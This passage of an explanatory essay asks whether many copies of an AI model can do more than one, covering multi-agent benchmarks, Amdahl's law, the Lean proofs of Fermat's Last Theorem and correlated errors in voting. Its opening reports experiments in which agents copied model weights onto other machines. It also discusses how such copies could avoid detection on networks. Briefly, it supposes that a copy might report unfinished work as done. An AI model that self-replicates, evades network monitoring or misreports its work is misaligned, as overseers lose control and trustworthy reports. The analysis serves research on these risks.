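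At full precision GLM-5.2 is far too large for household devices, since its weights alone would fill the memory of nearly 400 of those TV boxes. The models that do fit on such devices could not complete the whole task. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Even at that level, they would not be capable enough to get past real defences. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, the researchers had removed some security steps. Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' own software had started the agents, the agents had been told to spread, and the target machines required no login. His criticism applies to the claim that such systems could soon spread in the real world. The experiments give better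 evidence that models can work out how to use unfamiliar hardware, which older malicious programs could not do on their own. In one evaluation, a model with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of nine types of device.

### How conspicuous the copies would be

Sending a large model from one computer to another creates a lot of network traffic. According to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, argued that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would almost certainly attract attention. The objection is strongest for the most capable models. Nolan writes that some may have more than 5 trillion weights, which would take up 10 terabytes at 16 bits each, and they can run only in data centres.

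Small open-weight models are easier to copy without being noticed. The 27-billion-weight Qwen model takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits and about a quarter of that at 4 bits. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent had the new machine download the weights from a public website, as thousands of developers do every day, instead of sending them itself. Home networks are also usually unmonitored.

But a system that spreads this way gets poor hardware. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices would double every few days. If it doubled every three days without running out of vulnerable devices, eight devices would become a million in about seven weeks. At 15 boxes for each instance of the 26-billion-weight Gemma model, a million devices would run about 70,000 instances, all slow and much less capable than the models companies run in data centres.

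## What many copies can do faster than one

The third premise is that many copies together can solve what one cannot. Copies can divide a task, or they can all attempt the whole task and pool their answers, for instance by voting. Pooling helps only if the copies make different mistakes. Dividing the task can help even if they would all make the same mistakes, but how much depends on the task.

### Amdahl's law

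In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that the parts of a program that must run in order limit how much extra processors can speed it up. The same arithmetic applies to copies of an AI system. Suppose that one copy needs one unit of time for a task, and that a fraction *s* of the work has to happen in sequence. The rest, 1 − *s*, divides evenly among *n* copies. The group then needs *s* for the sequential part and (1 − *s*)/*n* for the rest, so it is faster than one copy by a factor of

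1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

If 5% of a task is sequential, 1,000 copies need 0.05 + 0.95/1,000 = 0.05095 of the original time, which makes them about 19.6 times faster. As more copies are added, the speedup approaches 1 divided by the sequential share, which is 20. A task that takes one copy 20 days will therefore take at least one day, however many copies work on it.

| Copies | 5% sequential | 1% sequential | 0.1% sequential |
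|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 times faster | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 91 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 99 | 909 |

If 5% of a task has to be done sequentially, most copies in a large group are idle for most of the run. With 1,000 copies, the sequential part takes up 98% of the run, and 999 copies have nothing to do during it.

Amdahl's law assumes that coordination takes no time. If each extra copy instead adds a small delay *c*, because somebody has to give it instructions and fit its result to the others, *n* copies need *s* + (1 − *s*)/*n* + *cn* of the original time. The time is shortest at *n* = √((1 − *s*)/*c*), and adding copies beyond that slows the group down. If 5% of the task can't be divided (*s* = 0.05) and each copy adds one ten-thousandth of the original time, the fastest group has about 97 copies and is 14 times faster than one. A group of 1,000 is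 less than seven times faster.

The sequential share can shrink, however. John Gustafson, another computer scientist, argued in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems, in which the part that can be divided has grown more than the part that can't. A better way of splitting the work can also reduce the sequential share.

### One agent playing every part

Amdahl's law is about elapsed time. When many copies use the same total compute as one, it is less clear that they have any advantage. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu et al., 2026) proves that under certain conditions they have none.

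Their proposition concerns workflows in which every agent runs on the same model. For example, a planner drafts the steps of a program, a programmer writes the code and a reviewer checks it. The three differ only in their instructions, their tools and when they act. At each step, the model receives one role's instructions and the conversation so far, and produces more text. A single instance could do this for each role in turn. Given the same conversation so far, the same weights would receive the same text, so each possible output would be exactly as likely as with three separate agents. This holds at every step, so the whole record of the work has the same probabilities either way.

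The proof needs three conditions. A tool must always return the same result for the same input. The rule for who acts next may depend only on the conversation and the tools' results. And the model must pick its words by a fixed rule, or with the same random numbers in both cases.

The single instance may even need less computation, because a language model can store its intermediate calculations for text it has already read in a KV cache. If ten agents act in turn, and each reads everything so far from the beginning and adds 1,000 tokens, they process 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on, for a total of 55,000. One instance that keeps its calculations processes 10,000.

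Xu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on workflows that an automatic design tool had produced. On a set of programming problems, one agent playing all the roles solved 91.1%, and separate agents solved 90.1%. On questions that require chaining facts from several documents, the single agent scored 68.4 and the separate agents 72.1. Its estimated cost on those questions was $0.53 instead of $1.44, assuming ideal reuse of saved calculations. The test also matched the proposition only loosely, because the single agent saw the whole conversation, while separate agents may see only part of it.

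When total compute is equal, the proposition means that extra copies of a model don't by themselves add any ability that one instance lacks. If a group of identical agents does better than a single agent answering directly, the gain comes from how the workflow divides, orders and checks the work, and one instance can follow the same workflow.

The proposition is about the number of steps, though, not the time they take. A thousand agents working for a day do as much as one agent working for nearly three years. The proposition also assumes that the text for each step fits in the model's context window, and no window could hold everything that a thousand agents read and write. The proposition would apply if one instance saved each role's text and reloaded it when that role's turn came. But that instance would then be working like a divided group whose members have short memories and take turns.

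### Which tasks gain from more agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave single agents extra rounds of reasoning to match the teams' total. Each team had one of four structures. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs. Centralised teams had a lead agent that assigned and checked work, decentralised teams debated among themselves, and hybrid teams combined a lead agent with debate.

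The table shows a single agent's average success rate on each benchmark and how much higher or lower the teams scored.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding facts across websites | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Workbench | office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
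| Terminal-Bench | command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft | crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Across all six benchmarks, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%. The financial questions were easy to divide. One agent could read company filings while others studied the news and the effects on operations, and a lead agent then combined their findings. In PlanCraft, by contrast, each move depends on the one before. A single agent made a diorite wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

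Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, because there was less room for improvement and the coordination overhead remained. But some teams improved slightly on Workbench, where a single agent already succeeded on 63% of tasks, and centralised teams did badly on Terminal-Bench, where a single agent succeeded on only 34%. The statistical model behind the threshold explains 37% of the variation in unseen results, although it identified the best structure in 87% of unseen cases.

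The paper reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures come from an estimate of the extra computation caused by coordination failures, but teams failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. The teams had at most four agents, so the study provides little evidence about groups of hundreds.

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner, an executor and a critic, all running on the same model with 7 billion weights. The planner set short-term goals, the executor chose every action, and the critic commented when the executor got stuck. An automatic search improved the instructions for each role by trial and error. The researchers first ran the search for a single executor and counted its calls to the model, then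 gave the team's search the same number of calls.

On 134 simulated household tasks, the executor alone succeeded at 88 before the search and 101 after it. The team succeeded at 103, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.80), and made 32.2 calls per task, against 18.0 for the single agent. The search ended with no special instructions for the planner or the critic. When the researchers let the team's search use two to three times as many calls, the team and the single agent tied. On a second benchmark, a simulated online shop, the team's average score was lower than the single agent's (0.185 against 0.245), though this could also have been chance.

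The result is evidence against adding advisers to a single chain of actions. The three roles took turns on each move and never worked on separate parts of the task at the same time, so the test could not measure what a group gains by dividing work. With only 134 tasks, it may also have been too small to detect an advantage of a few percentage points.

### When one working memory is not enough

These experiments used tasks that fit in one instance's context window. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models what happens as a task gets longer. A single agent keeps everything it has read in its context, and models tend to make more mistakes as their context fills up. A fresh agent starts with a short context but has only the information its predecessor passed on, which may be incomplete. Anchan and Sen call the first problem the attention tax and the second the handoff tax.

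In the model, a task is a chain of *L* steps, and it succeeds only if every step does. If a step fails with probability ε, its loss is −ln(1 − ε), so that adding the losses of all the steps corresponds to multiplying their chances of success. Each step adds *k* tokens to the single agent's context, and each extra token raises the loss by λ. The alternative is a chain of fresh agents that do one step each, starting from a summary of *s* tokens, with a loss of *h* at every handover. At step *t*, the single agent carries *k*(*t* − 1) − *s* more tokens than a fresh agent would. If the extra losses over the whole task exceed the cost of the handovers, the chain of fresh agents does better. This happens when

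*L* > 2(*h* + λ*s*) / (λ*k*).

Anchan and Sen's example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. Each transaction adds *k* = 400 tokens, a summary takes 300, λ is 0.000005 and *h* is 0.02. The formula gives 21.5, so one agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and longer ones should be handed to fresh agents partway through. For long ledgers, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2*h*/(λ*k*)), or 4.5 here, so handing over after every transaction is too often. If a fuller context caused no extra mistakes, λ would be zero and a single agent would do at least as well at any length.

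They then tested the model with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They measured how fast its accuracy fell on long ledgers and how much it lost at a handover, and from these predicted that agents doing five steps each would overtake a single agent at about 10 transactions. The divided system did succeed more often than the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was always within 9 percentage points of the prediction. They tested no ledgers shorter than 20 transactions, so they did not confirm that the lead changes at about 10. They also tested only one language model and one task.

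In an earlier trial, a longer context made the same model worse at following an instruction but hardly affected its arithmetic. When the context grew from about 100 tokens to about 63,000, the share of answers that left out a required final line rose from none to 25.5%, while the rate of arithmetic mistakes rose only from 5.5% to 6.0%. In the longer context, the instruction to include that line came tens of thousands of tokens earlier.

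In Anchan and Sen's model, a single agent that clears its context and continues from its own notes counts as a divided system. The benefit comes from the fresh context, not from a second agent, which agrees with the simulation proposition. Long projects need such handovers whether or not several copies run at once. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build the core of the Linux operating system. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000. A single agent would also have had to pass the project from session to session, and running 16 in parallel mainly saved time.

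Handovers cause the fewest problems when the notes can contain everything the next agent needs. Anchan and Sen cite a system that completed a million-step version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, without a mistake. A separate agent made each move, with voting to catch errors. Each agent received the exact position of every disc, so it needed nothing else from its predecessors.

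### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Formal mathematics has the same advantage and is the best-documented case of large groups dividing a hard task. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. In 2026 teams of Claude agents twice wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The agents didn't have to discover why the theorem is true, but they had to supply every detail that mathematicians leave out and a lot of background that nobody had yet written in Lean.

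According to Anthropic, dozens of agents completed the first version in 11 days in August 2026, using a research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. They proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses about 29,500, and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. This took about 6 billion output tokens. In several earlier attempts that failed, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), from a research lab at Columbia University, adds that the agents in those attempts duplicated each other's work.

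The attempt succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform members of the lab had built. DAPLab (2026) describes its central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. The final theorem is at the top, and each statement is above the smaller ones its proof relies on. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and the others could ask the platform which unproved pieces were ready to work on. Each statement also had a plain-language description so that agents could find and reuse it.

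Prove2Me stored each statement separately from its proof, so an agent could prove a large theorem using smaller statements that other agents were still working on. Agents could do in parallel what a mathematician would do in order. This reduced the sequential share of the work, which limits the speedup from adding agents under Amdahl's law. On the eleventh day, an agent proved the last open statement, and within seconds the platform marked everything that depended on it as proved.

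The weak point of this method is that a statement may be false. Agents can waste hours trying to prove it, and any proof that relies on it is worthless. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, says that other agents usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it. On the last day a false statement got past one reviewer, and another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case the reviewer had only argued about. The agents' time estimates were also unreliable. One step they had expected to take weeks took just over two hours, because an agent had already written most of the difficult part a few days earlier for something else. People contributed the one-line statement of the goal, occasional advice on priorities and some encouragement.

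For the second proof, Anthropic used 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, and they finished in 28.7 hours. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the set-up. The agents worked without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. They received 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 milestones towards it), a one-sentence sketch of the usual proof, the necessary definitions, and 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved. One agent was the lead, with instructions to split up the problem, and the other 999 were helpers.

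Each of the 1,000 agents had its own virtual machine, and they shared only a database and a code repository, where a program checked every finished proof. In earlier trials with a single shared machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs exhausted the memory, disk space or processing power, and the researchers had to stop or restart them.

Anthropic did not tell the agents how to use the database. *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that within ten minutes the lead agent had set up five tables for assigning tasks, publishing plans, exchanging notes, tracking subtasks and recording finished work. It first gave each statement to a group of 16 or 17 agents. After 27 minutes they had proved three statements, and the helpers thought 47 others were too hard for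 the time available. The lead set those 47 aside and moved almost all the agents to the remaining ten, which they proved in about 70 minutes. When the team returned to the harder statements, helpers increasingly created and claimed subtasks without waiting for the lead.

The last major obstacle was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, one of the deep results on which Wiles's proof depends. One agent had put the chance of finishing it below 1%. The lead eventually assigned about 750 helpers to it, and they broke it into 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep. They finished it after 28.4 hours, and Lean confirmed the complete proof 18 minutes later. Adding helpers could speed up the proof only because they kept finding smaller pieces to work on separately.

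### How much the thousand agents explain

Eleven days is about nine times as long as 28.7 hours, but the two runs differed in more than team size. The second team had a newer model and different tools, and no researcher steered its work. It also started with 47 results from the first proof and a list of milestones that served as a plan.

Token counts give a rough idea of how much of the speedup came from having more agents. The second team produced about 2 billion tokens, a third as many as the first, and its proof was a seventh as long. It wrote roughly 70 million tokens per hour, against 23 million for the first team. So the second team was nine times as fast because it wrote about three times as fast and had a third as much to write. The extra agents could account for much of the faster writing. The smaller amount of text probably owes more to the better model and the head start, though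 a better division of the work may have helped. The calculation is approximate because it leaves out time spent reading and waiting for Lean.

To separate these causes, researchers would have to give teams of different sizes the same model, tools and starting material. *Agensh* made this comparison on its software task, where increasing the number of agents from 128 to 1,024 raised the score only slightly. The Fermat runs do show what dividing work can achieve in a fixed time. An instance writing 35 tokens a second would need almost two years to produce 2 billion tokens, even without stopping to read or check anything.

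### Whether copies need supervision

Sotala expected copies of one mind to need no policing, because they would have the same goals. This is right for some goals. If every copy wants someone to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, none minds which copy does it, and none gains by leaving the work to the others.

Some goals refer to whoever holds them. "Finish my task" is worded the same way in every copy, but for one copy it means proving the Langlands–Tunnell theorem and for another it means something else. Philosophers call words such as "my" and "I" indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who is using them. Two copies with this goal have different aims, like two parents who each want their own child to win a race. If the copies share a machine, each has a reason to take memory that the other needs.

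Copies with identical weights can still have different goals, because agents get many of their specific aims from their instructions, which usually differ. Martin's team, for example, told one agent to assign work and 999 others to expect it. A fork inherits its original's exact instructions, but then both may start on the same task.

Copies with exactly the same goal still need some way to decide who does what. In 1972 the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of groups whose members share one goal but know different things, and so need rules about who reports what and who decides. The failed attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem look more like this kind of problem than a conflict of interest, because the agents were working towards the same theorem but lost track of what the others had done.

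Copies also make mistakes, whatever their goals. Agents in the 11-day run reviewed each other's statements. In the 1,000-agent run, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into allowed and forbidden) also checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate automatic monitor reviewed each action afterwards. So copying may remove much of the need for pay, contracts and other incentives, but groups of copies still have to assign work and check it. Lean made checking unusually easy, because an agent could not pass off an unfinished proof as complete. On a task without an automatic check, such as writing a market forecast, a copy could report its part as done when it wasn't, and another copy would have to spend time finding out.

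## Why copies make the same mistakes, and what makes them differ

A copy that checks another copy's market forecast runs on the same weights, so it may miss the mistake the first one made. Pooling copies' answers by a vote or an average has the same weakness. Juries and panels of experts often get good results by pooling their judgements, but whether pooling works for copies depends on how often they are wrong on the same questions.

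### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for pooling is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group decides by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability of voting correctly, which is more than a half, and the votes are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's any more likely. Then the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

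If *p* is 70%, all three members of a group of three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. A majority of 11 is right 92.2% of the time, and a majority of 101 more than 99.99%. Majority voting lowers accuracy when each member is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and larger groups do even worse.

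Votes may not be independent even if the voters never talk to each other, because their errors can have a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to assume otherwise. The voters may have heard the same lying witness, learned the same flawed method, or sat in the same hot and noisy room. Copies of an AI system share their weights, and usually their instructions and documents.

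Two imaginary models each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. The steady model has a 70% chance on every question. The uneven model has a 90% chance on three-quarters of the questions and a 10% chance on the rest, perhaps because its training text repeated some popular misconceptions. The table shows how often a majority of each model's copies is right.

| Copies voting | Steady model | Uneven model |
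|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 75.0% |
| No limit | 100% | 75.0% |

On the questions that the uneven model usually gets wrong, adding copies makes a wrong majority more likely. Condorcet's theorem does not apply to this model because it assumes both that votes are independent and that *p* is above a half. On any single question, the copies' votes are independent because each copy makes its own random choices, but *p* is below a half on a quarter of the questions. Across all the questions, *p* is 70%, but the votes are no longer independent, because when one copy is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as a general tension between the theorem's two assumptions, and it affects human juries too.

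### The effective number of copies

A short calculation shows how much a group loses when its members tend to be wrong together. Suppose that *n* copies each estimate a quantity, that each estimate has an error with variance *v* (the average squared distance from its mean), and that the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ. The variance of the group's average is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

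[*nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ*v*] / *n*² = *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*.

An average of *m* independent estimates would have variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the group is worth, its effective number of copies:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. Survey statisticians use the same formula, from Leslie Kish (1965), for interviews with people who are likely to give similar answers.

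| Error correlation ρ | 10 copies | 30 copies | 1,000 copies | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 23.3 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.906 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect in a small experiment, makes a thousand copies equivalent to only 91 independent ones. For the uneven model above, ρ is 0.57, so its copies are never equivalent to more than 1.75 independent ones, however many there are.

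The formula is exact for the variance of an average but only a guide for votes. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, worked out the limit for majority voting under a particular model of shared error. Each voter's judgement is a sum of a part common to the whole group and a part of its own, and ρ is the share of the variance that comes from the common part. If one voter is right with probability *p*, an infinitely large majority is still wrong with probability

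Φ(−Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) / √ρ),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. For a voter who is right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.1 would let a huge majority cut the error rate from 20% to 0.4%. At 0.5 the error rate would stop falling at about 12%, and at 0.9 at about 19%.

Li and Hai then measured this kind of correlation by having 28 language models vote on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking mathematical solutions, reviewing code, and spotting common misconceptions. When the same model voted repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of words, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean 0.84. A majority of three votes from one model was hardly better than a single vote. Open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. These figures exclude cases where a model approved or rejected nearly everything,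 because the method cannot estimate a correlation from votes that hardly vary.

### Thirty estimates worth one

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) tested copies of language models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they averaged the answers of teams of 2 to 30 copies. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 10 has an error of 2.

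Each error can be split into three parts: the model's overall bias, its typical error on that question, and a remainder that varies from one answer to the next. Averaging more answers shrinks only the remainder. For the median model, the question-specific part accounted for 90.6% of the variance, so ρ = 0.906. If the total variance of a single answer is 1, the question-specific part contributes 0.906 and the remainder 0.094. Averaging 30 answers cuts the remainder to 0.094/30 = 0.003, leaving a total of 0.909. Thirty copies are therefore equivalent to 1/0.909 = 1.10 independent ones.

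Teams of 30 copies had an average error only 1.7% lower than a single copy's for the median model, and 5.4% lower at best. If the copies' answers had been scattered around the truth on each question, the same averaging would have cut the error by 74–79%, but they were scattered around a wrong answer. The copies were not influencing one another, since teammates' errors were almost uncorrelated (between −0.010 and +0.032) once Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the error that all the copies shared on a question.

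Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with estimates drifting towards about a million. This shared pattern explained only a median 17% of the question-specific error. The rest might come from the models' training data, how the questions were constructed, or mistakes in the answer key. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, too few to be the main cause.

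Discussion did not help much either. In teams of five, the copies saw each other's answers and revised their own twice. The spread of their answers fell by 93%, but the question-specific error hardly changed. The average error was 2.281 orders of magnitude for one copy, 2.251 for five copies averaged, and 2.233 after the discussion, an improvement of 2.1% for 15 times as many generated answers. Copies that revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's improved by at least as much. A software fault had shown some agents wrong versions of their teammates' answers, but leaving out the affected teams did not change the result for teams of identical copies. Someone who saw only the final answers might have trusted the team more because its members agreed closely, although discussion had barely made them more accurate.

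These were fairly small models, and the researchers switched off their extended reasoning, so a frontier model might have a lower correlation. The correlation also depends on the task. On 15 questions about how many objects were in a container, ρ was 0.763, and teams of 30 copies of one model had 21.7% less error than a single copy.

Pooling works very well when the errors are random slips. If each copy made a mistake on 1% of the steps in a long calculation, and the mistakes of different copies were unrelated, a majority of nine copies would be wrong on about one step in 80 million. The group would have a 99% chance of completing a million steps without an error, while a single copy would have almost no chance. Voting worked this way in the million-step Towers of Hanoi solution, because each move was easy. Condorcet's conditions require a copy to be right more than half the time on every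 step, and a copy with a misconception does not meet that requirement.

### Different models share errors too

Using models from different developers instead of identical copies reduces the correlation between their mistakes, but by less than one might expect.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used nine AI models from seven families as judges, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, each judge decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. At this correlation, no panel, however large, could be worth more than 2.6.

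The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual records would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong together on 51 pairs, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Some pairs are harder than others, for people as well as models, but differences in difficulty explained only 7–14% of the gap between the majority's accuracy and the 94% estimate. Weighting the better judges more heavily, or using a standard statistical method for combining unreliable judges, closed at most 11% of that gap. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel.

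*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports similar figures for ten open-weight judges that chose the better of two answers. Because their votes were correlated, even a unanimous verdict counted as only 3.51 independent votes. Ignoring the correlation can make a chance result look statistically significant. In one test with 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of answers, treating every vote as independent gave *z* = 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Treating each pair as one observation gave *z* = 1.52.

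*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, on 568 forecasting questions about events that had since been decided. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three together worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Human forecasters also make correlated errors, but Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3, so an unlimited crowd of them would be worth between three and ten independent forecasters. A human crowd therefore gains more from its size than this panel of models did.

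### Many reports from one source

The copies in these experiments answered largely from their weights. Copies also often read documents, and when several read the same one, its errors become another shared cause of mistakes. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) compares two groups of three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. In the first group, one analyst has seen the firm's accounts, another has seen its bank payments, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. In the second group, all three have read the same credit report, so their matching predictions rest on one source of evidence. The title refers to a Sybil attack, in which one participant in a network pretends to be many.

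Bara's central result uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let Θ be the fact in question, *E* the evidence, and *Y* any collection of reports produced only from *E*. Then

*I*(Θ; *Y*) ≤ *I*(Θ; *E*).

Reports based only on the same evidence cannot together contain more information about a fact than the evidence does. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, and it holds for any number of reports, however different they look. Extra reports can still be useful, because a second reader may find something in a document that the first overlooked.

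The theorem assumes that the reports draw on nothing else. A language model also has knowledge from its training, stored in its weights, so a copy told only to summarise a document may correct it from memory, adding information the document lacks. But a second copy has the same weights, so it adds the same knowledge.

Bara called a small language model more than 20,000 times. Each copy read a memo about the quarterly revenue of an invented company. The memo gave one part of the revenue directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over an earlier figure, and the copy had to work out the total. The memo's figures were slightly off, as they often are in real documents. Bara then combined the copies' estimates into 95% intervals, ranges that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time, and counted how often they did.

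With one report per memo, the interval contained the truth 94.0% of the time. When Bara combined 32 reports on the same memo as if they were independent, the figure fell to 26.3%, because the interval had become much narrower while the estimates had hardly become more accurate. With 16 reports, the interval contained the truth 40.0% of the time when they were all on one memo and 92.7% of the time when they were on 16 independent memos, so the number of sources made the difference. With independent memos, a method that accounted for the sources did no better than one that ignored them.

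Copies reading the same memo also tended to misread it in the same way. As a result, correcting for the shared memo alone left the intervals somewhat too narrow, and they contained the truth as little as 85% of the time. Bara estimated the correlation between these reading errors at 0.719 from separate data, and after allowing for it, the intervals contained the truth 94–95% of the time. On these estimates, the shared reading errors limited the group more than the flaws in the memos did. Bara tested only one small model and one kind of artificial document, so other models may misread less consistently.

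A person who sees only the reports also can't always tell whether they come from one source. If two reports agree and each is right 70% of the time, the chance that they are correct is 70% if one is a copy of the other, and 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²) = 84.5% if they are independent. The reports look the same in both cases, so no rule that uses them alone can always give the right answer. Bara also tested a program that grouped reports by similarity of wording and counted each group as one source. Changing the wording raised its count by 1.4 on average, while increasing the true number of sources from one to four raised it by only 0.04. To judge how much their agreement should count, copies therefore have to record where each report's evidence came from.

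### When one success is enough

Pooling answers is necessary when nobody can tell which one is right. If a computer can check them, the group can stop at the first correct answer, so a copy can be useful even if it is wrong far more often than right.

Suppose a copy has a 1% chance of finding a proof in one attempt, and a program such as Lean can check each attempt. Voting would be hopeless, since about 99 attempts in 100 fail. But the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 63% for 100 attempts and 99.3% for 500.

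Shared weaknesses limit search as well. If a copy has a 2% chance on half the problems and none on the other half, its average is still 1%, but 500 attempts at each problem would solve only half of them. This limit is much looser than the one on voting, because a search needs copies to be right only occasionally, while a majority vote needs them to be right more often than wrong on the question.

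Extra copies extend a search much further when partial progress can be checked. Suppose a solution needs a chain of steps and a copy gets each step right half the time. If only the finished chain can be tested, each additional step doubles the number of attempts needed, so a thousand times as many copies can manage only about ten more steps. If each step can be tested separately, the group keeps every correct one and needs about two attempts per step, or 200 for a chain of 100. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had this advantage because they could check each smaller result in Lean. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, even chess, and that progress has come from searching more efficiently.

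In 2024, researchers showed that the share of programming problems a language model solved at least once kept rising as it made hundreds or thousands of attempts at each. Those problems had known solutions, but AI systems have since used search to produce new results. Genewein and colleagues list several that needed expensive runs, including faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, nearly a thousand confirmed security flaws in the Linux kernel, and a proof in Lean of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. The list doesn't show how much of this success came from making many attempts and how much from better models, which make each attempt more likely to succeed.

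Search also depends on the checker being right. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is correct and the checker mistakenly passes 1% of the wrong ones. Out of a thousand attempts, about one correct answer and ten wrong ones would pass, so an answer picked from these would have a 9% chance of being correct. Running more copies would produce more of both, so the odds would stay the same. Using another copy as the checker may make the problem worse, because that copy is likely to accept the same wrong answers. Lean, which checks proofs mechanically, avoids this problem.

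### Ways to make copies differ

Pooling copies' answers helps less when the copies tend to make the same mistakes, so developers try to make them less alike. They can vary each copy's random choices, instructions, tools or evidence, or change its weights.

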